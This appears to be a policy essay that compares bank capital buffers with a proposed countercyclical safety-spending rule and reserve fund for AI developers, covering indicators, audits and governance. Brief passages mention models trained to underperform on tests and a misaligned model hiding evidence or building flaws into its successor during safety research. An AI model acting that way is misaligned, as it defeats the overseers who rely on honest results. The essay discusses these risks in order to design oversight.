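| Chile's structural balance | Adjustment for copper prices and the business cycle | Lower targets for 2008 and 2009, and frequent changes since | Presidents and their finance ministers |
| Switzerland's debt brake | The spending limit | Delayed start for full compliance, and a longer deadline for pandemic debt | Parliament |

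Automatic rules did better than discretionary ones at building protection in good times. Spain's formula made banks save for years despite their objections, while most countries with a discretionary capital buffer had built little or none by 2020. Slovenia is the exception, since its officials repeatedly refused to remove a buffer, but keeping an existing requirement is probably easier than introducing one in a boom.

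Discretion worked better for releasing buffers than for building them. Spain's formula would have kept the fund from falling below a third of banks' estimated hidden losses, so the Banco de España cut this minimum to 10 percent in late 2008. Regulators released the Basel buffer just as quickly in 2020. Nobody with a stake in the decision objects to lower requirements in a crisis, so officials need less protection from pressure when lowering requirements than when raising them.

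Chile and Switzerland both use formulas to adjust their budget rules for the business cycle, but Chile has changed its targets much more often. This is probably because a Chilean president can change the target by decree, whereas a Swiss government needs Parliament's approval for an exception and a popular vote to change the constitution. An AI developer's safety framework is like Chile's target because the company under pressure can rewrite it. Independent experts can help keep the measurements unbiased, but they can't stop the company from changing the framework.

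Spain's provisions lasted until 2016. Since 2018, a new international accounting standard has again required banks to provide for expected losses. Banks estimate those losses largely with their own models, so they now do much of the calculation that the Banco de España had taken over. Duarte Neves notes that this gives banks substantial discretion, and that the estimates may themselves rise and fall with the cycle.

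## A countercyclical safety rule for AI developers, worked through

In banking, requirements that rise by formula in good times have a better record than those an official must decide to raise. Several writers have suggested similar rules for AI. The proposal closest to the capital buffer is in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which calls for safety requirements that tighten when AI capabilities surge and relax when progress slows.

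### Proposals so far

Mehta replaces the credit-to-GDP gap with a Capability Surge Index, which tracks how fast the industry's "effective compute-at-risk" is growing. For one model, this is the compute used in training multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model acts and one for how many systems and users it can reach. Dangerous-capability tests and benchmark scores supply faster warnings. A public coordinator would have to respond openly to the index but could depart from it, as bank regulators can from the Basel guide. A higher reading would mean more testing, more outside audits and tighter limits on what models may do inside the company.

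Mehta doesn't set a share of the budget, but two other proposals do. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require developers to devote perhaps 5 percent of their compute to safety at first and 25 percent later, with the government adjusting the minimum as it measures what models can do. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks for 25 percent once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the current model GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent figure is based on nuclear plants, where ptd finds that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. In an example from an older post, *Safety standards*, a developer whose model can copy itself without help must spend at least 5 percent of the model's training cost on security audits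 more than a month before deploying it.

These rules respond to how capable models are or how fast they improve, not to how hard developers are competing. Mehta concedes that the surge index can't distinguish a competitive race from progress that would have happened anyway. The rules also barely address slumps, when progress may be slow and safety teams short of money.

### What carries over from banking

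The table matches the parts of the bank buffer with possible counterparts for AI.

| Bank buffer | AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Safety staff, compute and testing time | Capital can sit unused until a loss, while safety work has to come before the harm |
| Risk-weighted assets | Research budget, or Mehta's compute-at-risk | A large budget need not mean a dangerous model |
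| Credit-to-GDP gap | An indicator of competitive pressure | Regulators have decades of data on credit and crises, and almost none on AI races |
| Higher requirement in a boom | Higher safety share in a tight race | Banks can build capital from profits, while a developer may lose time it can't buy back |
| Lower requirement in a crisis | None for the safety share | Safety work has to continue in a crisis |
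| Limits on dividends for a bank below its buffer | Limits on new training runs | Basel's limits leave the bank's operations alone, and these would not |

The fifth row is the most important. A bank's buffer protects its lending in a crisis (Bank of Canada, 2025). In an AI company, safety work is the activity that has to continue, so lowering the safety requirement at the peak of a race would be like telling banks to stop lending in a recession.

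Bank capital is therefore more like a reserve fund than a safety share, which should rise as a race tightens and stay up until the race eases. Banks can manage with one instrument because capital is what they lack when a boom ends. A developer runs short of time in a race and money in a slump, so it needs both a safety share that rises during races and a reserve fund for slumps.

Mehta lists further differences. Nobody can audit a developer's capabilities as an accountant audits a balance sheet, and no market continually reprices its risks. AI capabilities can change within weeks or quarters, while credit changes over years. AI also has no lender of last resort. A central bank can supply the financial system with money if buffers fail, but no agency could do anything similar once a misaligned AI system had spread. Mehta accepts that the borrowed ratios could give false assurance, and proposes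 to test them in exercises before anyone relies on them.

### A rule with numbers

Take an invented developer that spends $20 billion a year on research, counting work on both capabilities and safety. The rule requires it to spend at least 8 percent of this on safety. An indicator of competitive pressure, $g$, adds up to 8 percentage points, with the same thresholds as the Basel guide. The required share $s$, in percent, is

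$$s = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } g \le 2 \\ 8 + (g-2) & \text{if } 2 < g < 10 \\ 16 & \text{if } g \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

At $g = 6$ the developer owes 12 percent, or $2.4 billion. If the race tightens until $g$ reaches 10, it owes $3.2 billion.

The developer can find the extra $0.8 billion by cutting capability research or by taking resources from serving customers. The second option enlarges the research budget, which raises the amount needed to about $0.95 billion. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these sources for a developer whose regulator limits both the services customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. Taking compute from customers, with most of the safety work done early, cuts the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested, which also cut capability research, lowered the probability by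 less than one additional percentage point. But the model leaves out how rivals would respond.

One of the strongest objections to any compulsory safety share is that competing developers may respond by racing faster, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit in Gan's model. A required share of the research budget should do somewhat better than the share of all compute used in that model, because it makes speeding up more expensive. Each extra dollar of capability research requires 9 cents more safety spending when the share is 8 percent, and 19 cents more when it is 16 percent. The rule therefore acts like a tax on capability research that rises with the pressure to race, though a company competing for an enormous prize may choose to pay it.

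Now suppose investors lose confidence and the research budget falls to $12 billion. If the required safety share stays at 12 percent, the developer has to spend only $1.44 billion on safety. A reserve fund would have to supply $0.96 billion to keep safety work at $2.4 billion for a year. The amount depends on what happens to the race in the meantime.

| Competitive pressure after the fall | Required share | Safety spending from the $12 billion budget | Needed from the fund to reach $2.4 billion |
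|---|---|---|---|
| Eases to 2 or below | 8% | $0.96 billion | $1.44 billion |
| Stays at 6 | 12% | $1.44 billion | $0.96 billion |
| Rises to 10 | 16% | $1.92 billion | $0.48 billion |

The fund is needed most when the whole industry slows down, because the required share and the budget then fall together. The rule could limit the drop in required safety spending by holding the share at 12 percent for a year after a large fall in the budget. That year would also be a bad time to lay off safety researchers, because a calmer race would give them time to catch up.

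Each year, the developer could pay into the fund an extra amount equal to a fifth of its safety spending. If it spent $2.4 billion a year on safety, the fund would reach $0.96 billion in two years. But AI companies' budgets rarely stay constant, and when a developer grows quickly, its earlier payments are small relative to its current size. If its research budget had been $5 billion, then $10 billion, then $20 billion, with 12 percent spent on safety each year, three years of payments would total $0.84 billion.

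The largest developers can afford these sums, since $0.96 billion is less than 1 percent of the cash Anthropic held in the autumn of 2026. The fund should sit in an outside trust, like the money for dismantling nuclear plants, and should not hold the developer's own shares. It should pay only for safety work, and only when the research budget has fallen a stated amount, say 10 percent, below the previous year's average. A race should not unlock the fund, because a developer with plenty of money could then use it to replace ordinary safety spending and spend the savings on moving faster.

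### What to measure

Nobody can observe competitive pressure directly. The most natural substitute is the gap between the two leading developers' models. An invented scale could set $g$ at 10 when the models are level and lower it linearly to 2 when the leader is a year ahead. A six-month lead would then give a $g$ of 6 and a safety share of 12 percent.

Halving the safety share from 16 to 8 percent makes sense if a one-year lead halves the competitive pressure. In Gan's baseline, the same lead removes only about a fifth of the pressure, so halving the share would be far too generous. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth.

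Developers would want the gap to look wide, because a wide gap lowers the requirement for all of them. A company in second place could keep its best model out of the tests or train it to do badly, and a leader could train its model for the benchmark. Neither would have much reason to expose the other. Companies that look weak lose customers and investors, which provides some protection. The AI Futures Project also suggests including private benchmarks, retraining models on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and having automated auditors search a developer's research for signs that it taught a model to underperform.

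A regulator could instead use the time between releases, which anyone can measure. But a company could very easily manipulate it by bundling several improvements into one launch or calling a major new model an update. Worse, a rule that tightened with each release would give developers a reason to keep strong models to themselves. Mehta's proposal rightly concentrates on internal use, because the most capable versions appear there first and are regulated less than public products.

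Compute growth is the hardest of the three to hide, but it is a poor indicator of changing pressure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. An indicator based on growth would have stayed at its maximum in both years, so the rule would have worked like a fixed floor of 16 percent. Basel solves this problem by comparing credit with its long-run trend, but a trend estimated from three or four years of AI data would mean little.

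Outside estimates are also too rough to determine a legal duty, so a regulator would need the developers' own records. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million chips of a standard type. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Google's accounts don't separate DeepMind's chips from those that serve advertising or outside customers. The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors.

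Mehta's index combines data from all the largest developers, so it is harder for any one of them to shift the result. But there are only about five such companies, so the protection is modest. If they were equal in size and one hid a fifth of its compute-at-risk, the total would be 4 percent too low. Mehta would fix the scoring rules in advance, publish each company's own figure beside a standard one, and penalise false reports.

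The gap between models, measured by outside evaluators with access to unreleased ones, seems the best of these choices. It will still be wrong fairly often, so it is sensible to set the base high enough that a missed signal does limited damage, as bank regulators did with the positive neutral rate.

### Who decides, and how fast

The formula should raise the safety share automatically, because regulators tend to put off increases. An official could raise it further, but could lower it only after publishing the reasons. Payouts from the reserve fund need less protection from pressure, because nobody inside the company is likely to resist them.

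Someone still has to maintain the indicator and judge disputed cases. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau collect reports and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, evaluate them. Neither can currently compel companies to take part. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of the invented developer's research budget, so CAISI would be checking companies with far more money and staff.

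*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry body under government supervision, similar to those that oversee stockbrokers. Developers would fund the body, so it could pay salaries that government can't match, and each developer would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors. The body could write good audit rules, since its staff would know how the companies work. It should not control the safety share, because at the peak of a race every company on the board would gain from lowering it.

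Mehta warns that government officials could use the reporting system to punish companies that are out of political favour, or to pressure companies into working with intelligence agencies. The government's dispute with Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. The AI Futures Project notes that a rule on compute shares is safer in this respect than one based on officials' judgements of risk, because it applies the same number to every company. An automatic formula has the same advantage, as long as no single agency controls all the inputs.

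Banks get up to 12 months to build a larger capital buffer. IFP reports that the length of software tasks AI models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would more than triple over a 12-month notice period. Mehta therefore bases the index on data from the last few weeks or quarters, and allows controls to tighten as soon as a model fails a danger test.

But a safety team can't double in a month, so the notice period could depend on the resource. A developer can lengthen the tests of its next model immediately and move chips to safety work within weeks, while hiring and training researchers takes two or three quarters. In the example, the increase from 12 to 16 percent might go first to longer tests and more compute, and later shift towards salaries. Money the developer can't yet spend well should go to outside safety researchers, not back into capability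 research.

Advance notice also gives developers time to evade the rule. A company that expects the share to rise next quarter may rush to finish a training run before then. It has less to gain from rushing if the share rises gradually or if the formula averages recent readings, though averaging also makes the rule respond more slowly when pressure jumps.

### Auditing the share

An auditor first needs a record of what each chip did. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure:

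1. The developer logs every job on its chips, with the person or AI agent that started it, the type of chip, the hours used, and the code and data involved.
2. It converts the different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, using both AI and human reviewers. It also estimates how much compute was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as not advancing capabilities.
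4. An outside auditor checks the result.

Dean and Larsen would start by putting these reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial statements or another channel where false claims carry real liability. They expect executives facing such liability to check the figures carefully themselves.

They think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if a company tried to cheat. If this means 6 percent of all compute, it is accurate enough to enforce a limit on capability research but not to verify a safety share. Suppose research takes two thirds of a developer's compute and the rule requires 12 percent of research compute to go to safety. Safety is then 8 percent of all compute, and an error of 6 points could hide the fact that most of it was missing. An auditor would have to examine safety jobs much more closely than the rest,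 which is feasible because there are fewer of them.

Hidden compute is a separate problem. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors have to verify how the chips they can see are used and establish that there are no others. A developer might run capability research on chips rented through another company, which would make its safety share look larger than it is. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the costs and compute that go into a system, including earlier stages of its development. The rule's count should include work done by suppliers and affiliates.

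Relabelling is harder to detect than hidden chips, because much research serves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project would make developers publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety work, with some exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with every rival. But researchers might avoid using the company's best models and methods in work they have to publish, and so learn less about the systems that matter most. The project would therefore start at 5 percent, a level low enough to tolerate even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

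Another answer is to define safety work narrowly. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capability research than leave capability research uncounted. Applied to a safety share, their principle excludes doubtful projects. Training that makes a model more obedient and therefore easier to sell would not count, which is close to what Dafoe recommends. Some valuable safety work would also be excluded, and developers would have less reason to do it, but that seems acceptable because customers already pay for much of it.

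Even honest spending can produce little safety. A developer might meet its 12 percent spending requirement by repeating easy tests on expensive chips. Mehta suggests measuring the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. Under Mehta's illustrative access weights, 5,000 hours by testers who can only send the model questions count for no more than 1,000 hours by equally independent testers who can examine its internal workings. Repeated attempts at the same weakness would count for less. Such scores are cruder than a budget figure and easier to dispute, but they show when the spending is achieving nothing. A spending rule can only preserve the people and equipment that safety work needs, so evaluators still have to judge the work itself.

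### When AI does the research

IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to propose and test ideas on an unsolved problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent. One project can't establish how much of safety research AI can do, but a rule that counted only staff would already miss a good part of the research.

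Counting compute as well complicates the reserve fund. If a slump left chips idle, most of the money could go to salaries and outside testers. But if demand for chips stayed high while one developer's money ran short, the fund would have to pay for compute too, and $0.96 billion might not cover much.

People still need to do the work that should not be delegated to the systems under test. A misaligned model doing safety research could hide evidence against itself or build flaws into its successor, so people have to check that research, decide whether a risk is acceptable and have the authority to stop a release. The rule could therefore require a small fixed number of qualified people with those powers, like the minimum crew in a nuclear control room, alongside a safety share measured mostly in compute and money. The right number would depend on how many AI agents each person can supervise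 properly, which regulators could test.

### Foreign rivals and smaller companies

An AI version of banking's reciprocity would apply the safety share to any developer that sells in the country, wherever it is based. This would cover a foreign company that wants American or European customers, but not one that sells only in its home country or publishes its models for anyone to download.

The AI Futures Project thinks domestic limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to imitate and fewer American methods to steal. This is plausible, but only for the part of Chinese progress that depends on American progress. The project also suggests that the United States could relax its limit on risk if China sped up. That would be a competitor clause for a whole country, and like OpenAI's, it would reduce protection just as the race tightened.

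An international agreement would need verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or soon, partly because few companies own enough chips to matter. Mehta thinks common standards among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would discourage most developers from moving to escape the rules. If that third jurisdiction were not China, the agreement would not cover the most important foreign rivals.

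Smaller domestic companies can reasonably object that audits and fixed costs would weigh more heavily on them than on the leaders. Carnegie Endowment (2025) discusses rules that apply only to developers whose annual research spending or compute exceeds a threshold. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed limiting mandatory testing to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and to models above a certain size.

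A threshold of $1 billion would exempt start-ups, but at a 12 percent share, a company whose spending rose from $0.99 billion to $1.01 billion would suddenly owe about $121 million. The rule could avoid this jump by counting only the spending above $1 billion. A company with $1.1 billion would then owe $12 million, and the developer with $20 billion would owe $2.28 billion instead of $2.4 billion. Since a small company can also build a dangerous model, a separate trigger based on capability should apply to companies of any size.

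### Compared with other remedies

The table sets the rule beside four alternatives.

| Remedy | In a tight race | In a funding slump | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countercyclical share with a fund | Safety share rises | Fund keeps up the level for a time | A good indicator, a definition of safety work, and audits |
| Fixed floor on the share | Safety share holds | Level falls with the budget | A definition of safety work, and audits |
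| Common limit on speed | All developers slow down | Little effect | A definition of capability work, and audits |
| Liability | Accidents cost more, if courts can assign blame | Weak, since a failing company can't pay | Provable harm |
| Public funding | Outside research continues | Can replace some of what companies cut | Yearly budget votes |

A fixed floor is a serious alternative to the countercyclical rule. Suppose one developer spends 12 percent on safety for two years, while another spends 8 percent in a calm first year and 16 percent in a tense second year. If these percentages are treated as shares of each developer's compute, Gan's formula for safety learning implies that the second developer has 11 percent less safety knowledge after the first year and is still 1 percent behind after the second. It learned less in the first year, when new knowledge would have been useful for longest,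 and the extra compute in the second year had diminishing returns.

For research that builds lasting knowledge, a steady share is therefore better than one that rises only when competition intensifies. One reason to raise the share at the peak is that developers can't do some work in advance, such as testing the final model, monitoring its use and fixing the problems testers find. Another is political. Mehta argues that rules which visibly relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only get stricter. Both arguments support a high base with a small addition rather than the 8 plus 8 in the example.

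A speed limit shared by all developers slows the race itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year. They expect this to be too little on its own and would use the year to set up stronger rules. Imposing the limit by law would also avoid the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

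The AI Futures Project argues that any constant limit gains most of its extra time early, while models are still fairly weak, although extra time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research. The project would prefer to cap each company's risk of an irreversible AI takeover, perhaps at around 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. Such a cap would reward a company for anything that made its models safer, including methods that required no spending. But companies would press the assessors to call their models safe, and they would press hardest when a month's delay would hurt them most.

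A speed limit also doesn't ensure that developers use the extra time for safety, since they could move all the freed compute to serving customers. The AI Futures Project therefore combines minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, which leaves 5 percent for capability research in its example. A safety share and a speed limit need nearly the same audits, so adding a speed limit to a safety share would cost little more.

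Liability would let companies find the cheapest way to be safe without a regulator setting the share of their budgets that goes to safety. Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023) reports that the researchers who called for a third of AI budgets to go to safety also wanted companies to be legally liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. Insurance could turn distant liability into a yearly premium. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that ordinary insurance can't handle the extreme risks and proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If investors demanded higher interest when developers cut their tests, cutting tests during a race would become more expensive without a regulator having to act. But investors would need to know about the cuts, so audits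 would still be necessary.

Liability does less to encourage safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that this research has high initial costs and that many of its benefits go to others, so companies tend to do too little of it. A developer that discovers how to detect deception in models lowers its own liability, but it has no reason to count the discovery's value to its rivals. Public funding is the usual remedy, and a government can keep spending when every company is short of money.

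*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* estimates that the United States spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on AI safety, less than the invented developer does at 12 percent. The post cites a calculation by the economist Jones that people who care only about themselves should be willing to spend at least 1.8 percent of national income on reducing the danger, and about 8 percent on average across his simulations. Even if the danger justifies spending that much, researchers could not quickly put anything like those sums to good use.

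Public money would be most useful for funding basic research, paying independent testers and training people whom developers could hire when the required share rises. It could not pay for tests on a model that its developer won't let outsiders see, or give the company's own safety researchers more time before a launch.
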